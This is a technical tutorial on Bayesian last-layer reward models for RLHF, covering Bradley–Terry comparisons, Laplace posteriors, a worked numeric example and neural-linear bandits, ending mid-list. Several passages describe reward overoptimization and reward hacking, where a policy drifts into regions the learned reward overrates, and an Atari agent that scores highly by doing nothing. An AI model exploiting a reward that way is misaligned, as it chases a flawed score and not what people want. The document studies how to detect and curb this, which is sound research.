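# Bayesian last layers and neural-linear reward models for language-model feedback

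## Reward models and their last layer

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number meant to track how much people would like the response. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model towards answers that people prefer. Most reward models have two parts: a large language model that turns the text into a list of numbers, and a linear layer that turns the list into the score. Ordinary training fits a single value for each weight in the linear layer. A Bayesian last layer instead keeps a probability distribution over these weights, so every score comes with a measure of how well the data support it. The method adds little computation because the weights of the large language model keep their single fitted values.

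### From comparisons to a score

The training data are comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two responses, and picks one. Turning picks into scores takes an assumption about how scores give rise to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ at

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

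where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. Only the difference enters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

Training then looks for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. In practice this means minimising the cross-entropy loss

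$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big),$$

where $y_i^+$ is the response the annotator picked and $y_i^-$ the other one. A pair in the right order with a two-point lead adds 0.13 to the sum; the same lead in the wrong direction adds 2.13. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing reward models that report their uncertainty, starts from this same probability and loss.

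The body of the reward model is a language model without its word-predicting output layer. It reads the prompt and response and produces a vector $z$, the embedding, whose entries are the features. The reward head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get the reward, $r = w \cdot z$. For example, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, started from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They put a linear head on the last token and trained all the weights in the body and head together, in one pass over up to 300,000 comparisons. Their head has no bias term because a constant would cancel in the difference between two responses' rewards.

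If the body stays fixed, the Bradley–Terry probability becomes $\sigma(w \cdot (z - z'))$. As Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) point out in *Reviving The Classics*, this is logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings. Statisticians developed ways to measure uncertainty in logistic regression long before language models.

### What the score is for, and where a point estimate fails

Training returns a point estimate, which is a single value for each weight. It doesn't indicate how many other values would have explained the comparisons about as well, and this causes problems wherever the score is used.

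The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes $n$ responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Every score contains some error, and taking the maximum favours responses whose scores are too high. This effect grows with $n$. To measure how much additional data helps, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement, trained small reward models on its choices, and had these select from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For each small model they recorded the highest true reward that any $n$ achieved. This peak grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99% of the variation, against 57% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ fitted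 almost equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Under either formula, buying more comparisons at random is an expensive way to reduce errors in the score.

Reinforcement learning trains the language model (the policy) to write higher-scoring responses. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from where it started. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) describes how training leads to overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. The comparisons are a finite sample, and the policy's responses drift away from it into regions where the score is mistakenly high. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*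 (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had already charted overoptimization for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. In its reinforcement-learning runs, the KL penalty brought no measurable improvement in the true reward reached at a given divergence. This is not very surprising, since the penalty measures distance from the starting policy and does not depend on whether the comparisons cover the responses the policy now writes.

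Developers also use the reward model to decide which comparisons to pay for next, though a point estimate gives them little guidance. They can label the pairs whose predicted probability is nearest 0.5 or those with the largest gap in score, and Shen and colleagues tested both rules. But a probability of 0.5 may mean either that the training data contain nothing like the pair or that the two responses are about equally good, and a label is much more useful in the first case. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) selects pairs by uncertainty about the model's parameters, with a bonus for prompts unlike those already in the training set. This method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on a dataset of Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on one of news summaries. The bonus helped because batches chosen by uncertainty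 alone tended to contain many near-duplicates.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

One of the two readings of that 0.5 is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and which more comparisons could reduce. If a reward model trained only on comparisons of news summaries has to rank two proofs in number theory, its score for either proof is close to a guess. A few hundred comparisons of proofs would improve its scores.

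Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the labels. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response spends 356 words on the factors to weigh, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. Annotators disagree because some like long answers and some like short ones, so adding more annotators would not remove the disagreement. In the two datasets studied, 39% and 24% of pairs showed diverging preferences. Reward models largely fail to reflect this disagreement. One strong public model gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.84 where annotators agreed and 0.76 where most of them had called a tie.

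The law of total variance separates the two kinds exactly. Write $Y$ for the label (1 if the first response wins, 0 otherwise) and $p_w$ for the probability of a win under weights $w$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w[p_w]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w[p_w(1-p_w)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

If every plausible $w$ gives a pair the probability 0.5, the epistemic term is zero and the aleatoric term is 0.25, so a new label would give no information about $w$. If half of the plausible weights give 0.95 and the other half 0.05, the average is still 0.5 and the total still 0.25, but 0.20 of that total is now epistemic, and a single label would make one half of the weights much less plausible. Separating the two terms requires more than one plausible $w$.

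Which uncertainty counts as epistemic depends on the model one assumes. *RewardUQ* assumes each response has one fixed true reward, so all the randomness is in the annotator's choice and any spread in the reward itself is epistemic. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also makes the features random, to represent ambiguity in human preferences, and uses the distribution over the last layer only for epistemic uncertainty. Under either assumption, the label noise is large. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, 33.6% of them favored the response with the lower true reward. Melo and colleagues put typical agreement among human annotators at 60% to 75%.

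### Why the last layer

A distribution over all the weights of a language model is infeasible to compute, so researchers often approximate it with an ensemble, training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differ. But Melo and colleagues note that fine-tuning billions of weights several times is impractical in many settings. Policy training would also have to hold all of the copies in memory.

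A reward model's linear head is far smaller than its body. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings from Gemma 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Each embedding has 2,048 entries, so a linear head on top has 2,048 weights, roughly a millionth of the total. A full covariance matrix for those weights has about four million entries and takes up about 17 megabytes. The same matrix for the whole network would have about $4 \times 10^{18}$ entries. The head's linearity helps as much as its small size. With the features fixed, the regularised logistic loss has a single minimum, and a simple quadratic formula gives the uncertainty in the score from the uncertainty in the head's weights $w$. For an embedding of dimension $d$, this takes on the order of $d^2$ operations per response, in addition to the pass through the body that the score already requires.

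Zhang and colleagues, whose policy-training method is called AdvPO, add an argument unrelated to compute. The body learned its representations from enormous text corpora, and these carry over to many tasks, whereas the head learned only from the comparisons, so scarce preference data should mainly cause error in the head. In support, they cite experiments in which retraining just the last layer on cleaner data made a network much more robust to spurious correlations. The argument is persuasive when the body was not trained on the comparisons, but weaker when it was, as in AdvPO.

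### Three set-ups

Systems with a Bayesian last layer differ in where the features come from, and their results can be hard to compare for that reason.

Some reward models use a *frozen generic body*, an ordinary language model not trained to judge responses. Developers compute the embeddings once, store them, and fit only the head. Sun and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on stored embeddings of 10,000 examples in 28 seconds on a CPU. Fine-tuning Gemma 2B on the same number of examples took 4,755 seconds on a GPU, even with a method that updates only a small set of added weights. The small networks matched the fine-tuned models on a harmlessness dataset. On a helpfulness dataset they did worse, and the fine-tuned models gained more from additional and cleaner labels. Generic features evidently leave out some of what makes a response helpful. The approach appeals to Bayesians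 because everything learned from the comparisons goes into the head, where the posterior can account for it.

Others use a *frozen body already tuned for reward modelling*. *RewardUQ* freezes the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs, and fits a new head to a much smaller dataset. The features already separate good responses from bad ones, so the head has less to learn. Any errors the body learned from the 26 million pairs remain, and the posterior doesn't account for them because it covers only the head.

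In the remaining set-up, the *body is fine-tuned on the same comparisons as the head*. This is the standard way to train a reward model, and AdvPO computes the head's uncertainty after training, so it works with existing reward models. The drawback is that the same comparisons are used twice, first to shape the features so that they separate winners from losers, and then to estimate how much uncertainty remains about the head given those features.

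### Earlier forms of the idea

Bayesian treatment of the last layer alone is older than RLHF. Snoek, Rippel and colleagues (2015), in *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks*, cite examples going back to 2008. They were searching for good training settings for neural networks, where each trial takes a lot of computation and a model has to predict which setting to try next. The standard model, a Gaussian process, gives good uncertainty estimates, but its computation grows with the cube of the number of trials. Snoek and colleagues instead trained a small network on the trials so far and replaced its output layer with Bayesian linear regression. The computation then grew linearly with the number of trials and with the cube of the number of features, of which they used about 50.

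They also found that the choice of features can make the uncertainty estimates unreliable. With rectified linear units, the usual building block of deep networks, the error bars could become enormous and the search explored far too much. Bounded units gave reasonable error bars. To model whether a setting would work or crash, they replaced linear regression with Bayesian logistic regression, using a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. A Bradley–Terry head needs the same calculation.

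Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, applied the idea to rewards learned from comparisons. Their method, Bayesian REX, learned to play Atari games from 12 ranked demonstrations, which make 66 pairs, without access to the game score. They first trained a network to turn each game screen into 64 features. To reduce the risk of overfitting the features to so few preferences, they also trained the network on tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the next screen. Then they froze the network and sampled the linear reward weights $w$ by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The sampler proposes a small change to $w$, checks how well the new $w$ explains the preferences, and accepts or rejects it. Over a long run, it visits each $w$ in proportion to its posterior probability.

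Bayesian REX drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, without a graphics processor. It is fast because its features are frozen. The reward of a whole demonstration is the sum of $w \cdot z$ over its screens, which equals $w$ times the sum of the embeddings. Each demonstration therefore passes through the network only once and is stored as a vector of 64 numbers. Scoring all 12 demonstrations under a new $w$ then takes 768 multiplications. If the lower layers could change too, every proposal would require running every screen through the network again. The older approach, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, has to train a game-playing agent for each candidate reward, and took more than ten hours for one sample.

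The samples showed a failure that the mean predicted return would have hidden. In the game Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing survived until the emulator timed out, collecting a small predicted reward at every step. Its mean predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four trained policies, though its real score was zero. Its 5th-percentile return across the samples was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for that trained policy.

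In Breakout, the posterior at first made a good policy look riskier than an idle one. The policy trained on the MAP reward (the single most probable one) scored 401 points in the real game, but the 5th percentile of its return under the posterior was −370, compared with 1.0 for a policy that never released the ball. No demonstration had scored above 32, so the preferences contained no evidence about play at the good policy's level. After Brown and colleagues ranked one game from each policy against the original demonstrations and sampled again, the good policy's 5th percentile rose to 289 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5.

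## The posterior over a linear reward head

Brown and colleagues used sampling for Bayesian REX, but sampling gets slower as the number of weights grows. A Gaussian posterior avoids sampling because a mean vector and a covariance matrix describe it completely. The Gaussian is exact when annotators give numerical ratings with Gaussian noise, but it is an approximation when they only pick the response they prefer.

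### Numerical ratings: the exact case

Suppose annotators rate each response with a number, and the rating of response $i$ equals its true reward plus noise:

$$y_i = w\cdot z_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, v).$$

Before any ratings come in, let every weight have an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. The number $\lambda$ is the prior precision, and a large $\lambda$ means that large weights are unlikely. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the ratings. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

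$$-\log p(w \mid \text{data}) = \frac{1}{2v}\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot z_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \text{const}.$$

Everything here is quadratic in $w$, and a density whose negative logarithm is quadratic is a Gaussian. Multiplying out the squares gives $\tfrac12 w^\top H w - w^\top b$ plus a constant, with

$$H = \lambda I + \frac{1}{v}\sum_i z_i z_i^\top, \qquad b = \frac{1}{v}\sum_i y_i z_i .$$

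The minimum lies at $H^{-1}b$, so the posterior is $\mathcal{N}(H^{-1}b,\; H^{-1})$. $H$ is the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance. It starts at the prior precision, and each rating adds information only along the direction of its embedding.

With one feature, $\lambda = 1$ and $v = 1$, three responses with $z = 1$ and ratings of 2, 3 and 4 give $H = 1 + 3 = 4$ and $b = 9$. The posterior mean is $9/4 = 2.25$, below the average rating of 3 because the prior pulls it towards zero. The posterior standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$.

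The posterior mean is the same as the estimate from ordinary regularised regression. *Lecture notes* (2026), a text on Gaussian processes and feature learning, derives this result and concludes that the Bayesian version adds only the variance. For a new response $z$, the variance of the reward is $z^\top H^{-1} z$, and the variance of a new rating is $z^\top H^{-1} z + v$, where $v$ is the noise variance. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) describes the same model for linear probes on language models.

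The ratings $y_i$ appear in $b$ but not in $H$, so the width of the error bars depends on which responses the annotators rated, not on the ratings they gave. A developer could therefore compute every error bar before collecting any ratings, which is not possible with comparisons.

### Comparisons: the Laplace approximation

A comparison enters the Bradley–Terry model only through the feature difference $d_i = z_i^+ - z_i^-$, the winner's embedding minus the loser's. Under weights $w$ the winner had probability $p_i = \sigma(w\cdot d_i)$ of winning. With the same prior, the negative log posterior is, up to a constant,

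$$L(w) = \sum_i \log\big(1 + e^{-w\cdot d_i}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The logistic terms are not quadratic, so the posterior is not Gaussian. *Gaussian Process Priors for Dynamic Paired Comparison Modelling* (2019) notes that a Gaussian prior with a Bradley–Terry likelihood gives no closed-form posterior, and uses the Laplace approximation. When a paper calls the posterior over a Bradley–Terry head "closed form", it means closed form after this approximation.

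The approximation fits a Gaussian to the peak of the posterior. It begins by finding the peak, the MAP estimate, where the gradient of $L$ is zero:

$$\lambda w = \sum_i (1 - p_i)\, d_i .$$

Each comparison pulls the weights towards its difference vector, more strongly when the model gave the result a lower probability. The prior pulls the weights towards zero. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Laplace Redux* that ordinary training with weight decay is already a search for this minimum, because a penalty on squared weights is equivalent to a Gaussian prior. Developers can therefore add a Laplace posterior to a network that someone else trained.

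Next comes the curvature of $L$ at the peak. Differentiating the logistic loss twice gives $p(1-p)$, and so

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top .$$

Near the peak, $L(w)$ is approximately $L(w_{\text{MAP}}) + \tfrac12 (w - w_{\text{MAP}})^\top H (w - w_{\text{MAP}})$, with no linear term because the gradient is zero at the peak. Exponentiating the negative of this expression gives the posterior $w \sim \mathcal{N}(w_{\text{MAP}}, H^{-1})$. If training stops early, the gradient isn't quite zero and the Gaussian is centered slightly off the peak.

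According to Daxberger and colleagues, the Laplace approximation dates from the eighteenth century, and David MacKay brought it to neural networks. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applied it to logistic regression on preference labels, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies it to a language-model reward head with about 512 weights. The curvature matrix of a whole network is large and can have negative eigenvalues, which a precision matrix cannot have. With a linear head, every term $p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^\top$ has non-negative eigenvalues and $\lambda$ is positive, so $H$ has only positive eigenvalues and always has an inverse.

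Shen and colleagues arrive at nearly the same matrix without a prior. The sum in $H$ is known in classical statistics as the Fisher information, and its inverse is the covariance of the best-fitting weights when data are plentiful. With fewer comparisons than features, the sum has no inverse. If the differences are also linearly independent, some weight vector gets every comparison right, and the best-fitting weights grow without bound. Adding the prior makes the matrix invertible and keeps the best-fitting weights finite.

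Setting this $H$ beside the one for ratings shows that a comparison carries as much information as a direct measurement of the difference in reward with noise variance $1/(p(1-p))$. That variance is 4 when the model predicts even odds, 21 when it gives one response a 95% chance of being preferred, and 101 at 99%. Shen and colleagues liken a lopsided comparison to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how strong either player is.

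Unlike in the ratings case, the labels affect the error bars, because they move $w_{\text{MAP}}$, which changes every $p_i$ and therefore every weight in the sum.

### From weights to rewards, margins and probabilities

A linear function of a Gaussian vector is itself Gaussian, so the posterior over $w$ translates directly into one over scores. The reward of a response with embedding $z$ has mean $w_{\text{MAP}}\cdot z$ and standard deviation

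$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

The margin between two responses is their difference in reward. With $d = z - z'$, it has mean $m = w_{\text{MAP}}\cdot d$ and standard deviation

$$s = \sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}.$$

The predicted probability that the first response wins should average over all plausible margins, which means integrating $\sigma(t)$ against a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. This integral has no closed form, so another approximation enters. The logistic curve looks much like $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, after rescaling. *MALIBO* (2023), a paper on Bayesian optimisation, chooses the scale so that the two curves have equal slopes at zero. The logistic slope there is $1/4$ and that of $\Phi(at)$ is $a/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so $a^2 = \pi/8$. Averaging $\Phi(at)$ over a Gaussian is easy, since it amounts to asking how often one Gaussian variable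 exceeds another, and the answer is $\Phi\big(am/\sqrt{1 + a^2 s^2}\big)$. Swapping the logistic curve back in gives

$$p(y \succ y') \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) calls the factor $1/\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}$ an "uncertainty moderation term". It moves the probability towards one half as the margin becomes more uncertain, but never past it. The response with the higher mean reward therefore remains the predicted winner, so averaging over the posterior cannot change which response best-of-n selection returns. The uncertainty affects behaviour only if a system uses $u$ or $s$ explicitly or draws its weights at random.

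### A worked example

Suppose an embedding has two features, the first measuring how detailed a response is and the second how formal it is, and $\lambda = 1$. Annotators compare three pairs of responses. The two responses in each pair are equally formal, and annotators prefer the more detailed one. The feature differences are $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$.

By symmetry the second weight stays at zero. The condition for the first is

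$$w_1 = 2\,\sigma(-w_1) + 2\,\sigma(-2w_1).$$

Newton's method, which repeatedly jumps to the minimum of the local quadratic, starts from 0, reaches 0.80 in one step and settles at 0.88. With $w_{\text{MAP}} = (0.88, 0)$, the model gives the winners probabilities of 0.71, 0.71 and 0.85. The factors $p(1-p)$ are 0.207, 0.207 and 0.125, so

$$H_{11} = 1 + 0.207 + 0.207 + 4 \times 0.125 = 1.92, \qquad H_{22} = 1 .$$

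The off-diagonal entries are zero. The standard deviations are $1/\sqrt{1.92} = 0.72$ for the weight on detail and 1 for the weight on formality. The second is unchanged from the prior because no annotator has seen a pair that differs in formality.

In the first of two new pairs, the first response is more detailed by 1 and equally formal, so $d = (1,0)$. In the second, the first response is more detailed by 1 and more formal by 2, so $d = (1,2)$. Both pairs have a mean margin of 0.88, so a point estimate gives both a predicted probability of 0.71, but the posterior distribution of the margin differs between them. The last column of the table uses numerical integration over the exact posterior instead of the Laplace Gaussian.

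| New difference | Mean margin | Standard deviation of margin | Point-estimate probability | Averaged probability (Laplace) | Averaged probability (exact posterior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| (1, 2) | 0.88 | 2.13 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The exact posterior for the first weight is skewed, because three wins make negative values very unlikely but leave large positive values fairly plausible. Its mean is 0.98 and its standard deviation is 0.74, compared with 0.88 and 0.72 for the Laplace approximation. The approximation therefore gets the width about right but puts the centre slightly too low, which causes the small drop from 0.71 to 0.69 for the familiar pair. The larger drop for the unfamiliar pair is not an artefact of the approximation.

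The two pairs differ more than their averaged probabilities suggest. By the law of total variance, epistemic uncertainty under the Laplace posterior accounts for about 9% of the variance in the label for $(1,0)$ and about 41% for $(1,2)$. If the budget allows one more label, the second pair is clearly the better choice.

### Costs, and the unweighted shortcut

Let $D$ be the embedding width and $n$ the number of comparisons. Building $H$ takes about $nD^2$ multiplications, and inverting it takes on the order of $D^3$. Computing each error bar afterwards takes about $D^2$. For $D = 2{,}048$, that is roughly 0.2% of the multiplications a two-billion-parameter body uses to process a single token.

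Adding one comparison does not require a new inversion. If the comparison has difference $d$ and enters with weight $c$, the inverse changes by a matrix of rank one:

$$(H + c\,dd^\top)^{-1} = H^{-1} - \frac{c\,H^{-1}d\,d^\top H^{-1}}{1 + c\,d^\top H^{-1}d},$$

which takes on the order of $D^2$ operations. *Information-theoretic Analysis of Test Data Sensitivity in Uncertainty* (2023) derives the equivalent update for the ratings model. It also shows directly what a label buys. The variance of the labelled margin falls from $s^2$ to $s^2/(1 + cs^2)$. In the example, with $c = 0.207$, a label on $(1,2)$ would cut that pair's variance from 4.52 to 2.33, nearly by half. A label on $(1,0)$ would cut its variance by only 10%.

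For ratings the update is exact, with $c = 1/v$. For comparisons there is a snag, since a new label moves $w_{\text{MAP}}$ and so changes the weights $p_i(1-p_i)$ of all the old comparisons. Keeping $H$ correct means going back over the whole dataset. Many implementations avoid this by leaving the weights out:

$$V = \lambda I + \sum_i d_i d_i^\top .$$

In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) analyse an algorithm that uses the weighted matrix but run one that uses the unweighted matrix, because it takes less computation to update. *RewardUQ* follows them.

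The unweighted matrix is the information matrix for linear regression with Gaussian noise, as Shen and colleagues observe, here with a variance of 1. Using it for comparisons treats each vote as if the annotator had reported the reward difference as a number with only that much noise. Because the weight $p(1-p)$ is at most $1/4$, leaving it out counts each comparison at least four times, and lopsided ones many more times. In the worked example, the two comparisons with difference $(1,0)$ are counted about five times each and the one with $(2,0)$ eight times. The precision matrix becomes $\mathrm{diag}(7, 1)$, and the standard deviation of the first weight falls from 0.72 to 0.38.

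Multiplying all the error bars by a constant would not fix this, because the error isn't uniform. The shortcut makes error bars at most half as long as they should be in directions with plenty of data, where the prior hardly matters. It leaves them unchanged in directions without data, such as the second weight, whose standard deviation is 1 under both matrices. The shortcut therefore exaggerates the difference in uncertainty between familiar and unfamiliar responses. This may do little harm when a system ranks candidate pairs by uncertainty and labels the most uncertain, but it matters more when the system subtracts the error bar from the reward or reports it as a confidence interval.

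The correct error bar is at most $\sqrt{\kappa}$ times the unweighted one, where Das and colleagues define $\kappa$ as the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$ for any pair. This factor is at most 4.7 if margins can reach 3 ($\kappa = 22$) and 12 if they can reach 5 ($\kappa = 150$). *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) also uses an unweighted matrix, but multiplies the estimation error by a worst-case constant to make up for the missing weights. Its bounds are therefore valid, but too wide to serve as error bars. Practical systems tend to keep the unweighted matrix and tune the constant.

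The saving is also smaller than it first appears. When the body is frozen and the feature differences are in memory, rebuilding the weighted $H$ for 100,000 comparisons at $D = 2{,}048$ takes about $4 \times 10^{11}$ multiplications, which is trivial for a current GPU. When the body is also training, the embeddings change and both matrices need rebuilding. The shortcut is most useful when the features are frozen and updates come after every label or two. Even then, a system could add each new comparison to $H$, weighted by its current value of $p(1-p)$, and recompute the whole matrix occasionally.

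### What comparisons cannot identify

Any feature that takes equal values in both responses cancels from the reward difference, as does a constant added to every reward. Such a feature contributes nothing to $H$, and its weight stays at the prior.

In the worked example, formality cancelled in all three pairs. Suppose two new responses, both very formal, have embeddings $(3,5)$ and $(2,5)$. The standard deviations of their rewards are 5.4 and 5.2, almost entirely because the weight on formality is unknown. The errors in the two rewards are nearly identical and cancel on subtraction. The embeddings differ by $(1,0)$, and the standard deviation of the margin is only 0.72. The model can therefore predict which response is better with fair confidence, even though its estimates of the individual rewards are very uncertain.

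Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the gap is unbounded. One prompt has two responses with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, so every comparison has a difference of $(0, \pm 1)$ and the data give no information about the weight on the first feature. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the uncertainty about the first response's reward grows without bound, while the uncertainty about the margin stays at or below 1 in their normalisation. They fix this by subtracting a reference vector from every embedding before computing the uncertainty, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged and removes whatever the response shares with the reference. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

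A single reference vector removes what all responses have in common, but not features that vary between prompts. An embedding of a prompt and response contains much information about the prompt, such as its language and subject. Much of this cancels when both responses answer the same prompt, so the rewards for a French cookery question and an English legal one have no common zero point. Zhu and colleagues also require the weights to sum to zero. In the simplest case, where each response has its own indicator feature, that constraint removes exactly the unidentified constant, provided the comparisons connect all the responses. With learned embeddings, the constraint generally doesn't remove the directions that no comparison covers, because these can lie anywhere in the embedding space.

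Comparisons across prompts supply some of the missing information. Annotators judge whether an answer to one question is better than an answer to a different question, so prompt features no longer cancel. Shen and colleagues found that, with every selection method they tested, the reward model learned more per label from these comparisons than from pairs that shared a prompt. However, their annotator was another reward model, which can score any two texts on one scale. People may find such comparisons much harder.

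The distinction affects any method that puts an error bar on a single response. *RewardUQ* forms a confidence interval for each reward, then bounds the preference probability by pairing the top of one interval with the bottom of the other, which adds the two error bars together. For $(3,5)$ and $(2,5)$ the sum is 10.6, nearly fifteen times the margin's standard deviation. The sum is never smaller than the margin's standard deviation, so the interval is conservative, but the excess comes from shared features that do not affect which response wins. A system that has both embeddings can compute $\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}$ directly with no more computation. A system that penalises each response separately during policy training has no second response to subtract, so it needs some kind of reference, or it will penalise responses for features of the prompt.

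### What sets the size of an error bar

In a direction that no comparison covers, the standard deviation of a reward is the length of the embedding in that direction divided by $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Dividing $\lambda$ by 100 therefore makes these error bars ten times longer, even with the same data. Doubling every feature while holding $\lambda$ fixed has the same effect on the scores as dividing $\lambda$ by four, so a value of $\lambda$ can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the features.

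A default such as $\lambda = 1$ can unrealistically imply that annotators would be almost unanimous about nearly every pair. For example, if two responses differ by about 1 in each of 2,048 features, the prior standard deviation of their margin is $\sqrt{2048} \approx 45$. A prior standard deviation of 2, which allows for close contests, requires $\lambda = 512$.

With plentiful data, $\lambda$ has little effect in the directions that the comparisons cover. With scarce data it affects those directions too, partly through the comparison weights $p(1-p)$. In the worked example, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the first weight of the reward head from 0.88 to 2.21. The model then assigns higher probability to the three observed results, so each comparison adds less precision, and the standard deviation of the first weight rises from 0.72 to 1.75. The averaged probability for $(1,0)$ is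 now 0.82, against 0.90 from the point estimate. The unweighted shortcut would miss almost all of the increase in standard deviation, giving a rise from only 0.38 to 0.40.

The penalty in training must also match the prior in $H$, which is easy to get wrong. *RewardUQ* fits its weights with a loss averaged over the comparisons plus a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, but its $H$ sums over the comparisons and uses the same $\lambda$. Averaging the loss without also dividing the penalty by $n$ multiplies the prior precision by $n$. With $n$ about 62,000 and $\lambda = 0.01$, the fitted weights correspond to a prior precision of about 620, while the error bars use a precision of 0.01. For an embedding of length 1 in a direction the comparisons don't cover, this changes the standard deviation from 0.04 to 10.

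Daxberger and colleagues describe two ways to choose $\lambda$ from data. One is to maximise the probability of held-out labels. This can leave the model overconfident on inputs unlike the training set, because the held-out labels come from the same distribution and test mainly the directions that the data already cover. One proposed correction adds a term that rewards uncertainty on a separate set of unfamiliar inputs. The other approach needs no held-out data. It maximises the evidence, the probability of the observed labels averaged over the prior, for which the Laplace approximation gives

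$$\log p(\text{data}\mid\lambda) \approx -L(w_{\text{MAP}}) + \frac{D}{2}\log\lambda - \frac12 \log\det H .$$

The last two terms penalise a prior much wider than the posterior. In the worked example, the approximation gives an evidence of 0.209, close to the exact 0.211. Maximising the evidence would work badly there, because three results in the same direction are most probable under a prior with very large weights. The evidence therefore keeps rising as $\lambda$ falls to zero, and the error bars grow without limit. Estimating how large the weights should be requires some comparisons that go the other way.

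Many developers instead multiply the computed error bars by a constant. *RewardUQ* uses 0.5 for the Bayesian head and 2 for two of its other methods. The constant can correct the overall size of the bars but doesn't change their relative sizes, which are determined by $\lambda$ and the features.

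## Neural-linear bandits and dueling Thompson sampling

Developers can collect comparisons in rounds and use the posterior over the head to decide which comparisons to request next. Researchers first studied this kind of choice in bandit problems, where the feedback is usually a number instead of a comparison.

### The neural-linear loop

In a contextual bandit, an agent sees a context, picks one of several actions, and observes only that action's reward. Its regret is the total reward of the best possible choices minus the total reward it received. A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest predicted reward. If unlucky early rewards make a good action look poor, the agent can stop trying it and never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

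In Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the agent draws one set of weights from its posterior and takes the action that is best under that draw. It therefore sometimes tries uncertain actions with lower mean rewards, and does so less often as the posterior narrows. Suppose one action has a mean reward of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has a mean of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two are independent, the agent chooses the second in 35% of draws. If further trials leave its mean at 0.8 but shrink its standard deviation to 0.1, the share falls to 8%.

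Thompson sampling needs a posterior, and the neural-linear agent keeps one for the last layer only. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, ran it as a loop:

1. Train a network on the data so far to predict the reward of each action.
2. Freeze the network and pass every past context through it to get the features $z$.
3. Compute the exact posterior of a Bayesian linear regression from features to rewards, separately for each action.
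4. For a new context, draw one weight vector per action and take the action with the largest $w \cdot z$.
5. Observe the reward and update the posterior of the chosen action.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, and return to step 1 at regular intervals.

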